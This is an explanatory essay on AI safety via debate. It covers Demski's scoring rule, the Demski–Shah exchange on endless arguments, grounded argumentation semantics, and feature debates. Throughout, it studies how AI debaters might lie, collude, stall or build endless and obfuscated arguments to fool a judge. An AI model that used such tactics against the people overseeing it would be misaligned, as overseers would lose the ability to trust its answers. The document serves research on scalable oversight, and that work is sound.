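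The same arithmetic applies to a debater who is telling the truth. Suppose AI 1 has made a false claim and AI 2 can expose it. Exposing it earns AI 2 a point, but AI 1 may then produce a false defeater. If AI 2 expects this with probability f, its expected score for exposing the claim is 1 − 2(1 − p)f. At p = 10% and f = 60%, that is −0.08, so AI 2 does slightly better by conceding and letting the false claim stand.

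The threshold stays the same even if AI 2 can answer the false defeater, because that answer would face the same odds. In the comments on his essay, Demski agreed that the probability of a false defeater has to stay below 50% in every case, and called this a pretty high bar.

A bigger penalty deters more lies but also discourages more critics. If true refutations succeed 80% of the time and false ones 30%, then at p = 10% any loss between about 1.4 and 3.7 points makes debaters refute lies and leave true statements alone. If false refutations succeed more often than true ones, no penalty can achieve both. The exact penalty of two points therefore matters less than the gap between the two success rates, r and f. That gap depends on whether lies are harder to tell than to refute, which is the hope behind all debate.

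Demski roughly estimated that lying should be more than twice as hard as telling the truth, and ideally much harder. He recognized that lies vary, so a general argument would have to compare the easiest lie with the hardest true refutation. The odds also depend on what each side expects of the other. Lying becomes safe if critics rarely speak up, but it becomes riskier if debaters rarely try to lie, because a critic then has little to fear from speaking up.

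Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that a trained critic can push f very high. In the runs where Kenton and colleagues set no length cap, Bob won almost every time, although the model could initially solve a little under two-thirds of the problems, so many of his wins were probably against correct solutions. The researchers also used the true answers to train a critic to convince the judge, but it learned slowly. They suspect the judge was too noisy and too stubborn, which would lower r. Their judge gave a single verdict at the end, so these experiments don't test Demski's rule, but a judge applying that rule would be open to the same tricks on every turn.

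### A debate with no last turn in sight

Demski needed both the random ending and the running total so that a debater's incentives would be the same on every turn.

If the chance of stopping is always 10%, a debate that has lasted nine turns will last ten more on average, the same as at the start, so no turn is safer for a lie than any other. If the chance rose to 60% after the tenth turn, debaters would save their lies until then. A cap on length has the same effect because it gives debaters a known last turn. With a 10% chance of stopping, a cap of thirty turns would cut off about 4% of debates if nobody conceded.

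The running total gives a debater who has already lied a reason to stop. Suppose AI 2 has told three lies, AI 1 has refuted them all, and AI 2's score is −3. Conceding now would leave that score unchanged, while another lie would lower it by 0.8 points on average. AI 2 faced the same odds before its first lie. If only the final result counted, a losing debater would have no reason to concede. Demski observed that such a debater would attack every honest argument for even a slim chance of winning.

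Most designs still base the payoff on the whole exchange. Kenton's team gives Alice's rebuttal the same reward as her original solution, so a bad rebuttal to a fair criticism brings no extra penalty if she wins anyway. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the judge also sets the payoffs based on all the messages.

A random ending discourages lies, but when a debater lies anyway, the judge may never hear the reply.

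### Training on the next reply

Because debaters receive points turn by turn, developers can train an AI on each statement using two judgments, one of the statement itself and one of the reply to it. In the kitten debate, AI 1's opening proposal scores −2, AI 2's objection scores +1 − 2 = −1, and AI 1's answer scores +1. Later statements don't change these scores.

Researchers call this kind of training myopic because it doesn't reward a system for what happens later. Demski wanted debaters to respond honestly to the current state of the argument. A debater trained on the final result might instead make a weak claim now to set a trap three turns later.

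Demski also thought that honesty would be easier to build up this way. He called a statement "a-honest" if no honest reply could immediately make the judge disbelieve it. Early in training, honest replies often expose false opening statements, so debaters learn to open truthfully. They then learn to make honest first replies for the same reason, and then honest second replies. A "b-honest" statement, by contrast, would survive a debate of many steps. To learn to make such statements, a debater needs opponents who can already trace a long argument to its error, and there are none early in training.

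The drawback is that the judge can trust fewer kinds of answer. If a proposed route through the cities is longer than its defender says, the other debater can show this in one reply by pointing to the distance that is wrong. But if the judge can add only two numbers, no single reply can show that the total of a million numbers is wrong. Demski therefore claimed only that his version covers problems like those in NP, not the PSPACE problems that Irving and his co-authors had hoped to reach.

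One commenter thought this gave up too much, because if the judge can't rely on claims lower down in a large argument, a few bad ones are enough to spoil most answers. Demski suggested training debaters until they are a-honest, freezing a copy, and letting the judge consult that copy while training the next generation. The judge could then check more, so the new debaters would have to be honest about more. But he had no training procedure that would produce the first a-honest generation.

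### Kovařík's case for zero-sum payoffs

Under Demski's rule, each defeater gives one side a point and takes two from the other, so the combined score falls by one and the game is not zero-sum. Vojtěch Kovařík had argued that payoffs must be zero-sum. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes his argument in full and tries to answer it.

Kovařík imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but there is a 10% chance that it would only confuse the judge. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the debater has a 50% chance of winning by staying silent. Silence is then worth zero on average. If the judge follows the explanation, the chance of winning rises to 55%. If confusion leads to a draw, speaking is worth 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = +0.09, so the debater speaks. If a confused judge makes both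 sides lose, speaking is worth 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01, so the debater stays silent.

Kovařík warned that, in general, debaters whose payoffs are not fully opposed may have to choose between exposing each other's mistakes and protecting their shared reward. Under Demski's rule, two debaters who never objected to anything would both finish with zero, which is better than the −1 each AI got for arguing about the kitten.

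Demski agreed about the penalty for confusion, which his rule doesn't include. He also accepted that the wider warning applies to his game if false defeaters are always available. The game then looks like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain by hurting the other, but both do worse if both keep doing it. A debater who isn't sure the opponent is honest may sensibly resign as early as possible to avoid repeatedly losing two points.

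Demski was less worried that the debaters would collude. A system trained only on the current statement and the next reply gains nothing by holding back in the hope of a later favor, so he expected it to take the point. He conceded that training might still produce a system that makes its own plans and colludes, which other safety methods would have to prevent.

Demski rejected zero-sum payoffs mainly because he couldn't combine them with a running total. If a defeater earns K points and the other side loses the same K, a lie that the opponent always refutes is worth K − (1 − p)K = pK. This is positive for any p above zero, so raising K doesn't help. To discourage the lie, the loss has to be larger than the gain. Demski later gave up most of his case for the extra point, but a designer who insists on zero-sum scores at every turn still can't make the loss larger than the gain.

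Demski saw another advantage in letting both debaters be honest. If developers had a tool that could detect when an AI was thinking about how to deceive them, they could penalize those thoughts in either debater under his rule. In a zero-sum debate, once the first debater has given the best answer, the second has to argue for a worse one, and the penalty might stop it from learning to play at all. Demski admitted that this advantage disappears if the rules force the second debater to give a different answer before conceding.

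More recent work shows that opposition can make learning harder. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know in advance what the judge will accept and who, over a series of questions, see only the verdict on each debate. The paper constructs cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating critic raises good-faith objections to help the judge reach the right conclusion.

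This doesn't refute Kovařík, because the cooperating debaters already share the goal of getting the right answer, and people who need debate to supervise an AI can't assume their debaters do. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) tries to create a shared goal through training. It pairs one AI with a second that gives it feedback, and rewards both when the response is safe and doesn't refuse a harmless request. But if a judge decides when to give that reward, both AIs gain by fooling the judge.

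Lechner and colleagues also found that debaters can be very sensitive to a judge's mistakes. In some of their examples, cooperating debaters who would make at most d errors with a perfect judge make a number of errors proportional to d × k when k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from k corrupted ones, the error rate eventually falls to about the rate of corruption. The judge in Lechner and colleagues' model rules once per debate, so the result doesn't directly apply to a judge who scores every turn. But Demski's judge makes many more rulings, each before hearing the reply, and debaters would learn from all of them.

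### Honest debaters concede too soon

If Demski's rule works, most debates end almost immediately. The first debater gives a good answer, and the second concedes because it has no honest objection. Developers then collect very little data on later turns, even though they need debaters who can defeat dishonest objections.

Demski thought this wouldn't slow training much, because a second debater gains by speaking up whenever the first gives a poor answer. But debaters might get worse at refuting lies if they rarely have to do it. At p = 10%, lying again raises a debater's expected score once refutations succeed less than 55.6% of the time.

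Requiring the second debater to object would give it more practice. In Kenton's experiments, Bob always writes a critique, and roughly half of each training batch goes to improving his critiques. One version of Bob's instructions tells him to confirm a correct solution, but his reward still rises when the judge rejects that solution. Under Demski's rule, having to object to a good answer would push the second debater to tell the kind of lie that the two-point loss is supposed to prevent.

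Developers also can't take a quick concession as a sign that training has succeeded. A debater may concede honestly, because it has found nothing wrong, or only because it expects a false defeater. Agents may also agree on a falsehood from the start. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) describes a model in which all the agents give the right answer or all give the wrong one, depending on whether the number of agents is even or odd. Someone would have to check the answer independently to tell these cases apart, and developers use debate because they often can't do that.

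## Debates that could go on forever: the dispute between Demski and Shah

Suppose a losing debater never concedes and always finds another reply that convinces the judge. Ada answers the question, Ben refutes her answer, Ada refutes his refutation, and so on, with each move refuting the one before. High-school debate judges often follow the rule that a move stands unless a standing move refutes it.

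If the chain stops after n moves, the judge can work backwards. Nothing refutes the last move, so it stands. It defeats the move before it, which leaves the one before that standing, and so on back to Ada's answer.

| Moves made | Moves that stand | Ada's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stands |
| 2 | 2 | Falls |
| 3 | 1, 3 | Stands |
| 4 | 2, 4 | Falls |
| 5 | 1, 3, 5 | Stands |

Ada makes the odd-numbered moves, and Ada's answer stands exactly when the total number of moves, n, is odd. Whoever speaks last therefore wins, regardless of who is right.

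A random ending barely changes this. If the debate stops after each move with probability p, the chance that it stops on one of Ada's moves is

p + p(1 − p)² + p(1 − p)⁴ + … = 1 / (2 − p)

At p = 10% this is 52.6%, and it gets closer to 50% as debates get longer. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski estimated that a losing debater who keeps arguing has a 50–50 chance of winning, which is better than conceding.

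One commenter described how a chain like this might arise. A speaks for 10 minutes, B takes 20 to explain why A is wrong, A takes 40 to answer, and B takes 80. In each reply, the speaker grants that the other is right in most cases, describes an exception, and explains why the previous speech sounded so convincing. Ten such speeches would last 10,230 minutes, or about a week without sleep. The judge would have to stop the debate at some point, and that choice would determine the winner.

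### What a cautious judge accepts

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a theory of argumentation based only on which arguments attack which, regardless of their content. His most cautious way of deciding what to accept is called the grounded reading. The judge first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then discards every argument that an accepted one attacks. This may leave some of the remaining arguments without attackers, so the judge accepts those too and repeats the process until nothing changes.

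On a chain of five moves, the judge accepts move 5, discards 4, accepts 3, discards 2 and accepts 1, as in the table. On an endless chain, every move has a later move that attacks it, so the judge has nothing to accept in the first round and therefore nothing to discard. Under the grounded reading, the judge accepts neither Ada's answer nor Ben's objection, nor anything they say afterwards.

The rule about standing moves doesn't by itself determine which moves stand in the endless chain. It allows all the odd moves to stand and all the even ones to fall, or the reverse. Ada would prefer the first reading and Ben the second, and a cautious judge has no reason to choose either.

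Two arguments are enough to cause the same problem. *ω-Groundedness of argumentation and completeness of grounded dialectical proof procedures* gives a program in which p holds unless q does, and q holds unless p does. The grounded reading accepts neither p nor q, and a judge would be in the same position with two witnesses who each call the other a liar.

Accepting nothing keeps the judge from endorsing a falsehood. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who argued with Demski at length in the comments, suggested letting the judge say "I don't know", in which case neither debater gets a reward or they split it. But if the judge says this whenever a chain has no end, a debater about to lose can get a draw by never stopping.

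How long the grounded process takes depends on how many attackers each argument has. According to *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025), a dispute with n arguments needs at most n rounds. If there are infinitely many arguments but each has only finitely many attackers, the process may run forever, but it reaches each argument it will ever accept after finitely many rounds. If arguments can have infinitely many attackers, the process may need infinitely many rounds to reach some of the arguments it accepts.

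*ω-Groundedness of argumentation and completeness of grounded dialectical proof procedures* gives a small example of this failure. A₀ attacks A₁, A₁ attacks A₂, and so on without end, while every odd-numbered argument also attacks B. Nothing attacks A₀, so the process accepts A₀, then A₂, then A₄, and so on, rejecting the odd-numbered arguments one by one. Each of B's attackers is eventually rejected, but infinitely many remain after any finite number of rounds, so a judge who checked every objection to B would never finish.

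A debate does better here because Ben has to pick one objection. Say Ada answers B and Ben attacks it with A₇. Ada replies with A₆, Ben with A₅, and they continue down the sequence until Ada plays A₀, which nothing attacks. Ben loses, and the debate has lasted nine moves. He loses whichever objection he picks, but he can make the debate last 1,003 moves by starting from A₁₀₀₁. Every such debate ends, but no limit set in advance would be long enough for all of them.

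### When a verdict has settled, and when the judge knows it

In 1965 the mathematician E. Mark Gold and the philosopher Hilary Putnam separately studied computations that can revise their answers. Such a procedure keeps issuing guesses, and it succeeds if it changes its guess only finitely many times and the guess it settles on is right. It never has to indicate that a guess is final.

One example is the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. The procedure runs the program, guesses "no" while it is running, and switches to "yes" if it stops. It changes its guess at most once and always ends up right. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide such questions in finite time. If the program is still running after a billion steps, "no" might be the final guess or might change on the next step.

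Guessing becomes deciding when a second computation takes the question and calculates how many steps are enough for the guess to have settled. In a debate, this would be a stopping rule with a guarantee. Such a rule is easy to write for a sum of eight numbers, because repeated halving always gets down to two numbers in the same number of rounds. Nobody knows how to write one for an open-ended dispute about policy.

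In some debates, the judge's verdict eventually stops changing, but the judge can never know that it is final. Ada might claim that no whole number has a certain property, while Ben may name a counterexample on any turn. A judge who believes Ada until Ben names one will end up right, as long as Ben eventually finds a counterexample if there is one. But if Ada is right, the judge can never rule out that Ben will name one on his next turn. The endless chain of refutations is worse, because the verdict flips on every move and never settles.

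This kind of guessing can't resolve some disputes, even in principle. Andrews and San Mauro consider infinite disputes in which a program can tell which arguments attack which. They prove that deciding whether the grounded reading accepts an argument is then "Π¹₁-complete", which is far beyond what a procedure that revises its guesses can get right. For finite disputes, a computer can decide this in polynomial time.

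The hardest cases need arguments with infinitely many attackers. Ordinary language allows this if replies can be any length. Capping the length of each turn makes the number of possible replies finite, though still far too large to go through them all.

### Shah's proof that an honest first speaker wins

Shah argued that honest debaters can win without Demski's +1/−2 scoring, as long as their arguments come to an end. His proof covers a debate with no turn limit and a single winner. Ada speaks first, and the proof assumes the following:

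- Ada's true answer has a finite argument tree. The judge can check the claims at the ends directly, and can check every other claim if told the right answers to the questions below it.
- The judge never approves a false claim when the subclaims offered for it are true.
- Ada is able to find the tree.
- On each turn, Ben has to dispute one of her subclaims or concede.

Ada gives her answer and the subclaims that support it. Ben disputes one of them, and she supports it with subclaims of its own. Each dispute takes them one level down the tree, so if the tree has D levels below the answer, they reach a claim with no subclaims after at most D disputes. The judge checks that claim, finds it true, and rules for Ada.

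Honesty is therefore an equilibrium strategy for Ada, since she can't do better than winning every time. If both debaters answer at the same time, an honest debater has at least an even chance of winning, by a similar argument. Nobody can guarantee more than that in a symmetric zero-sum game, so honesty is again an equilibrium strategy.

The first assumption is a weak form of factored cognition, in which the debaters break the question down and a person only checks the pieces. In the strong form, the person can break it down unaided. The proof would also work for some infinite trees, like the one behind B, because it only requires every path to end. But a turn limit of N would require a tree no more than N levels deep for every question, and Shah said such trees presumably don't always exist.

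The proof covers the case where Ada tells the truth, but a judge also needs to know what happens when she lies. By the second assumption, a false answer always has at least one false subclaim that a capable Ben can dispute. If Ada's tree ends, the path Ben chooses leads to a claim the judge can see is false, and Ben wins. If her tree never ends, the debate may go on forever. A judge who rules only at the ends of trees therefore won't endorse Ada's lie against a capable opponent, but might never reject it.

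Shah first thought he could derive that the tree exists from Demski's own assumption that someone can always explain what is wrong with a bad argument. To support an answer, you would give the best objection to it, then the best reply, and continue until nobody had anything to add. Demski asked him to try this on the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If it was fish but no surviving evidence shows this, then no argument, however large, supports the true answer.

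Shah replied that the honest answer would be that nobody can tell, and that an opponent who claimed to know better would fail when challenged. But he eventually accepted that Demski's assumption doesn't seem to guarantee a tree. Another gap in his construction was that the judge had to trust that each objection was the best available. Shah pointed out that it would be if both debaters played perfectly, and Demski answered that the judge would then need a way to verify perfect play.

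### An endless argument that 2 + 2 = 5

Demski also objected to the assumption that Ben has to dispute one of Ada's subclaims. In a free-form debate, Ben can make his own argument instead. Demski illustrated this with the question of what 2 + 2 is. The example is clearest with a judge who can only check steps that add or subtract one.

Ada says 2 + 2 is 4. She moves 1 from the first 2 to the second, which gives 1 + 3. That is 4, and since she has only moved a 1 across, 2 + 2 must be 4 as well. The judge can check all of this.

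Ben says 5 and argues as follows.

| Ben's claim | Ben's support |
|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 6, and 5 is one less than 6 |
| 2 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 4 = 7, and 6 is one less than 7 |
| 2 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 5 = 8, and 7 is one less than 8 |

The table could continue forever. Each step is valid, because if the sum on the right were true, the claim on the left would be too. Ben always has one too many, but he never has to defend the extra one in a sum the judge can check.

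When Ada asks which of her claims is wrong, Ben says he doesn't know. Her argument might be huge, and he can tell it contains a mistake because his own argument shows the answer is 5. He then asks her which of *his* claims is wrong. If she tries to answer, the debate moves into his tree and stays there.

Ada could ask how deep his tree goes. If the debate never ended, she would eventually catch him out whatever number he gave. If it ends at some unknown point, he can say "a million levels" and probably get away with it. If debaters can choose which points to answer, he may also be able to ignore the question. Demski accepted Shah's proof provided the rules keep the dispute inside Ada's argument. For an endless debate, he would also accept a way of forcing debaters to answer questions, such as a judge who assumes that anyone who keeps dodging is lying.

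Shah said that he preferred the rules of Barnes and her colleagues, under which each side attacks the other's argument. A debater who attacked nothing would in effect be admitting that the other argument was probably right. Demski replied that, as a precaution, those rules let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. Ben could keep choosing Ada's objections to his own argument. Shah said that if this became a problem, the debaters could explore both arguments in parallel, which would only double the work.

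This remedy works for the sum. Ben has to dispute something in Ada's argument in the first round, and the judge checks it and finds that she is right. Her argument is now complete, while his still depends on 2 + 3 being 6. In general, if Ada's tree is D levels deep, exploring both trees takes at most 2D disputes, whatever Ben's tree looks like, but the debate has to last that long.

The judge also has to decide what to do with Ben's unfinished argument. Researchers who build automated argument systems face this problem when a program gets stuck in a loop while building an argument. In *ω-Groundedness of argumentation and completeness of grounded dialectical proof procedures*, an endless argument can't support its own conclusion but can still attack others. In one example, a computer accepts a conclusion *a* unless it can show another conclusion, *α*. To show *α* it needs f(0), which needs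 f(1), and so on. When someone asks about *a*, the computer keeps trying to show *α* and never answers. This endless attempt blocks *a* even though it doesn't establish *α*.

Ben's argument could block Ada's in the same way if hers assumed that nobody had shown the answer isn't 4. But in that framework, one argument can attack another only by contradicting one of its assumptions, and an argument that ends entirely in established facts has none. So Ada only has to finish exploring her own tree, not Ben's, which would be impossible to finish. Exploring both in parallel gives her the turns to do it.

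One commenter suggested using cross-examination to make each debater commit to a whole argument tree. The opponent would then point out the tree's weakest claim or a branch that never ends, which would be easy to do with Ben's. If the trees are very large, this requires debaters with unlimited computing power. The commenter expected ordinary debaters to be limited to problems like those in NP because of obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments too large for either side to find the faulty step.

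### When every argument has a convincing reply

Finite trees help only if the judge recognizes a sound argument at the end. Demski had worried about a judge who can be talked out of anything. Shah considered the worst case, in which every argument, honest or dishonest, has a reply that convinces the judge. He claimed that no scoring rule could then make honesty the only equilibrium.

He reasoned that the debaters can't tell honesty from dishonesty by looking at the game. Honest arguments were supposed to stand out because, at least sometimes, they have no defeater. If every argument has one, then for any way of playing there should be an equivalent way that is at least sometimes dishonest.

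Suppose a judge says only "convinced" or "not convinced", and on each turn a debater can either give a convincing reply or concede. A scoring rule can reward replies, penalize refuted claims or give extra points for the last word, but it can't reward truth, because the judge reacts the same way to true and false replies.

Under Demski's rule, two equilibria can arise. In one, the debaters expect each other to leave honest statements unchallenged and refute lies. Lying then loses points, so both stay honest. In the other, both expect Ada to refute anything Ben says. If the debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, an objection would lose him 0.8 points on average. He therefore concedes even if Ada opened with a lie, and she has no reason to stop lying. In both cases, the judge sees a convincing opening statement followed by a concession.

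So the argument works for this judge. It is less secure for a judge who reacts by degrees, because even if everything has a convincing reply, some replies may be more convincing than others. If true replies raised the judge's credence to 95% and false ones only to 60%, a score based on credence could favor the truth. A designer could also base the score on length if false replies had to be longer. Shah himself allowed that the AI might learn from some method outside the debate which arguments are good. His conclusion holds only if true and false replies look alike in every way the score can take into account.

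In the worst case, Shah expected that either the first debater would say something and the second would concede, or each would refute whatever the other just said until one of them got the last word. In the opposite case, where every line of argument ends before the debate does, the honest debater always makes the last convincing reply and honesty is the only equilibrium. If most lines end in time but some don't, honesty is usually the better strategy, but a dishonest one can sometimes do equally well.

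Demski agreed about the favorable case but thought that honesty would be fragile elsewhere. A debater could lie only when it would otherwise have to concede. Under zero-sum scoring, this strategy would do no worse than honesty if every lie led to an endless exchange, and better if opponents failed to refute some of the lies, so training might favor it. Shah replied that honest claims sometimes have no convincing false reply, and that the more often this happens, the less such a debater can gain.

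### False replies that exist but are hard to find

Demski was reluctant to assume that there are sound arguments nobody could make the judge reject. He thought it safer to assume that, for any given claim, some possible string of text would turn the judge against it. Image classifiers can make absurd mistakes when someone alters a few details of a picture. People seem less vulnerable, but he had no strong reason to think they were immune.

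He fell back on a weaker assumption, that convincing false replies exist but are harder to find than true ones. This might be enough to keep debaters honest during training, though it wouldn't stop debaters clever enough to find every possible reply.

To illustrate the assumption's possible effect with invented numbers, suppose a debater privately tries out candidate replies and can tell which would convince the judge. Of these candidates, 1 in 20 is a convincing true refutation when the opponent has lied, and 1 in 1,000 is a convincing false refutation when the opponent has told the truth.

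| Candidates tried | Chance of refuting a lie | Chance of refuting a truth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 2% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 18% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

A stronger search helps the honest debater at first, but then mostly helps the liar. Under Demski's rule, with a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, honest critics do better to keep quiet once false replies succeed more than 55.6% of the time. In this example, that happens after about 810 candidates. The assumption may therefore hold for today's debaters but fail for stronger ones, the ones people most need help supervising.

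Another commenter gave the example of a street debate about whether the universe needs a god to explain it. One person asks who created god, the other says that god has always existed, the first asks why the universe can't always have existed, and neither runs out of short replies that sound right. The commenter thought the original claim was wrong, but that explaining why would require ideas about simplicity that are hard to get across quickly. This is an anecdote, and people in a street debate don't have to break their arguments into checkable steps, but it suggests that finding a plausible false reply can take very little effort.

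Demski also argued from the fact that training changes a model in many small steps. A debater surrounded by skilled honest opponents would at first lie badly and be caught, so each small step towards lying would lose it points. To gain from lying, it would have to "invent the whole art of lying" in a single step. Shah agreed that a difference in difficulty could support the claim that debate will lead to honest behavior in practice.

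After spelling this out, Demski became somewhat less confident in debate, including the usual zero-sum kind. He realized that reasoning in terms of an honest equilibrium meant assuming that some sound arguments have no convincing false reply, when he had meant to assume only that such replies were hard to find. The training argument avoids that assumption but relies on others, and he thought it would be difficult to become confident in those.

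The exchange also undercut most of Demski's case for his scoring rule. He had made the loss larger than the gain so that a beaten debater would concede instead of arguing forever. But a debater can argue forever only if it can find a convincing reply to almost anything, and then no scoring rule can ensure honesty. If such replies are hard to find during training, the debater will run out of them under other scoring rules too. Demski concluded that the situation "would have to be pretty weird" for his rule to be useful. He still thought debaters who refuse to give up were a problem, but probably not one his rule could help with.

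### Surviving the next reply and surviving the whole debate

Demski based his hopes for training on what he called a-honest statements, which no honest reply can immediately refute. The definition is circular, because a reply counts as honest only if it is a-honest too. If a chain of refutations ends, the last move is a-honest, the one before it isn't, and the judge can work back to the start. If the chain never ends, the definition allows either the odd moves or the even moves to be the a-honest ones. Something else has to decide between them, and Demski relied on honest refutations being easier to find.

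Demski doubted that training could make debaters b-honest one turn at a time, because a b-honest statement has to survive a debate of many steps. To show that debaters are b-honest on one turn, you would need to know that they will probably be b-honest on every later turn. He expected debaters trained towards this goal to learn subtle arguments that push the contradiction ever further from the original claim. Judges would then have little reason to trust unchallenged claims, which would give the debaters even less reason to become honest.

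Ada can refute "2 + 2 = 5" in one reply because her whole argument fits into a single turn. When the true answer needs a much larger argument tree, an opponent like Ben can avoid refutation for any number of steps as long as the debate stays inside his own argument, so a longer debate won't expose him.

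## Bounding what is still unsaid: feature debates and early stopping

A judge can safely stop a debate early if nothing the debaters have left to say could change the verdict. To know this, the judge needs a limit on how much the unsaid arguments are worth. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes a simple kind of debate in which a judge can sometimes calculate that limit.

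In a feature debate, the world is an endless list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the true answer to a question depends on some of them. The features of a used car, for example, might include its mileage, its service record and the state of its brakes. Both debaters know the value of every feature, while the judge starts out knowing only how likely each possible set of values is.

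The debate has N rounds and runs as follows:

1. Each debater gives an answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the other's.
2. A coin toss decides who speaks first. In each round, both debaters reveal one feature that nobody has revealed before.
3. The judge updates an estimate of the true answer after each feature. If the question is yes-or-no, this estimate is the judge's credence in "yes".
4. After N rounds, the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins.

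The debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the true one. Suppose Ada gives the car a 90% chance of lasting five more years, and Ben gives it 60%. The judge's final estimate is 80%, which is closer to Ada's answer, so Ada wins. If someone who knew every feature would have said 65%, the debate error is 25 percentage points. Each debater's reward is the opponent's distance from the judge's estimate minus their own, so Ada gets 0.1 and Ben gets −0.1.

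Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never lie about a feature. The judge can check one feature per debate, so an opponent who points out a lie can get the liar penalized. They also assume that the judge treats the revealed features as if they were chosen at random, although each debater chose them to win.

### How many rounds are enough

If the true answer depends on at most N features, N rounds are enough for the judge to learn it. Either debater can reveal all of those features in N turns, and the opponent can't prevent it. So neither debater can do better than to give the true answer at the start.

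Kovařík and Carey prove that when the answer depends on just one more feature, N + 1 in total, the worst-case debate error can be 1, the maximum. For some questions, the average error is one half. They also describe three kinds of question that cause problems.

Some questions burden one side more than the other. Suppose a car is roadworthy only if its brakes, tyres, steering and lights all pass inspection, and all four do. Ada has to reveal all four results to prove it, while Ben only has to avoid helping her, so he talks about the colour of the seats. In a three-round debate, Ada runs out of turns after revealing three results. If the judge initially gave each part an even chance of passing, those results raise the judge's credence that the car is roadworthy from 6% to 50%. If the judge gave each part a 1% chance, the credence reaches only 1%. To make the judge's error exactly 1, Kovařík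 and Carey use features whose required values the judge gave zero probability until a debater revealed them.

Some questions stay open until the end. Suppose a hallway light has four switches and is on if an odd number of them are up (an exclusive-or). If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the judge's credence stays at 50% until the debaters have revealed all four, because the last switch could always reverse the answer. With three rounds, either debater can keep the judge at 50% by refusing to reveal any switch. Both debaters then do best to answer 0.5, which is always wrong by one half.

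That failure is easy to notice, because the judge ends up as unsure as at the start. A judge who expects switches to be down can instead end up confidently wrong. Suppose the judge gives each switch a 1% chance of being up, but all four are up, so the light is off.

| Switches revealed | Judge's credence that the light is on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 99% |
| 4 | 0% |

If the judge's 1% figure is right, all four switches will be up in only one in 100 million hallways. But Kovařík and Carey note that this kind of behavior could become normal if the judge's expectations are biased.

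**Questions with distracting evidence.** Suppose Ben reveals that someone replaced the car's odometer. The judge's estimate collapses, then recovers when Ada reveals paperwork confirming the mileage. Ben and Ada have each used one turn, but Ada still has to make her original case. If that case takes four turns, and Ben can raise three such problems that each take two turns to explain away, Ada needs ten turns in all, and Ben can win a shorter debate by stalling.

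These failures are less serious when debaters can make claims about more than one feature. In a hallway with 1,048,576 switches, Ada could write down after each switch whether the count so far is odd, and Ben could point to the line he thinks is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge can check arguments of this kind by reading very little. Here the judge would read 20 bits to find Ben's line and 3 more to check it, even though the answer depends on every switch. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) instead lets Ben object that Ada's claim depends too heavily on single pieces of evidence, as it would if she claimed a majority with 50 out of 99. Kovařík and Carey considered higher-level claims critical to the success of debate, but left them out of their model.

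### Adding up independent evidence

A judge can say much more about the arguments still to come if the features are independent evidence, meaning that once you know the answer, learning one feature doesn't help you predict the others. Among cars that will last, for example, those with a full service record would be no more likely than the rest to have good brakes. Kovařík and Carey consider independence a reasonable approximation for choosing a car, and an especially good one for survey answers from unconnected people.

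Under Bayes' rule, a new piece of evidence multiplies the judge's odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the answer is yes ÷ chance of it if the answer is no)

If 60% of the cars that last have a full service record and 30% of the cars that fail do, the record doubles the odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With independent evidence, the judge's log-odds after n arguments are

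bₙ = b₀ + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

where b₀ is the starting log-odds and each e is the logarithm of the ratio in brackets. Evidence for "yes" has a positive e and evidence for "no" a negative one. The size of e, ignoring the sign, is the strength of the argument. In natural logarithms, which the figures below also use, the service record has a strength of 0.69.

Each debater should use the N strongest arguments for their side. The order doesn't matter, because the judge adds the arguments up. Neither debater gains by speaking last, and each can work out in advance what the judge will conclude, so in equilibrium both debaters give the same answer.

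### When the judge may stop

Suppose the debaters present their strongest arguments first. If the trailing side's last argument had strength s and r rounds remain, that side can recover at most r × s. The judge can stop as soon as r × s is less than the other side's lead.

For example, Ada says "yes" and Ben says "no". The judge's log-odds are +3.0, a credence of 95%. Ben's last argument had strength 0.4 and six rounds remain, so he can recover at most 6 × 0.4 = 2.4. Even then the judge would be at +0.6, or 65%, and Ada would still win. With sixteen rounds left, Ben could recover up to 6.4 and bring the judge down to −3.4, or 3%, so the judge would have to keep listening.

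A debater's lead is the judge's distance from the midpoint of the two answers, which isn't always 50%. If Ada had said 90% and Ben 60%, Ben would win once the judge fell below 75%, or log-odds of 1.1. Ada's lead would be only 1.9, and six more arguments of strength 0.4 could overturn it.

The calculation also assumes that Ada never has to help Ben. In a feature debate, each debater must reveal something new on every turn. If Ada had run out of features that helped her or made no difference, her six remaining turns could add another 2.4 to Ben's side. He could then recover 4.8 in all, and stopping at +3.0 would be unsafe. Letting debaters pass on a turn would solve this.

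Stopping early this way gives the same verdict as the full N rounds would, but that verdict may still be wrong. Suppose there are 100 equally reliable witnesses, 90 for Ada and 10 for Ben, and each shifts the log-odds by 0.4. In ten rounds, each side calls ten witnesses and the evidence cancels out, so a judge who began at 50% ends there. If all 100 had spoken, the log-odds would have been +32, which is near certainty in Ada's favor.

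Kovařík and Carey also limit this error. If the answer depends on at most K features and the debaters have revealed 2N of them, the judge's log-odds can be off by at most (K − 2N) times the strength of the stronger of the two sides' last arguments. For the witnesses, this limit is 80 × 0.4 = 32, which equals the actual error.

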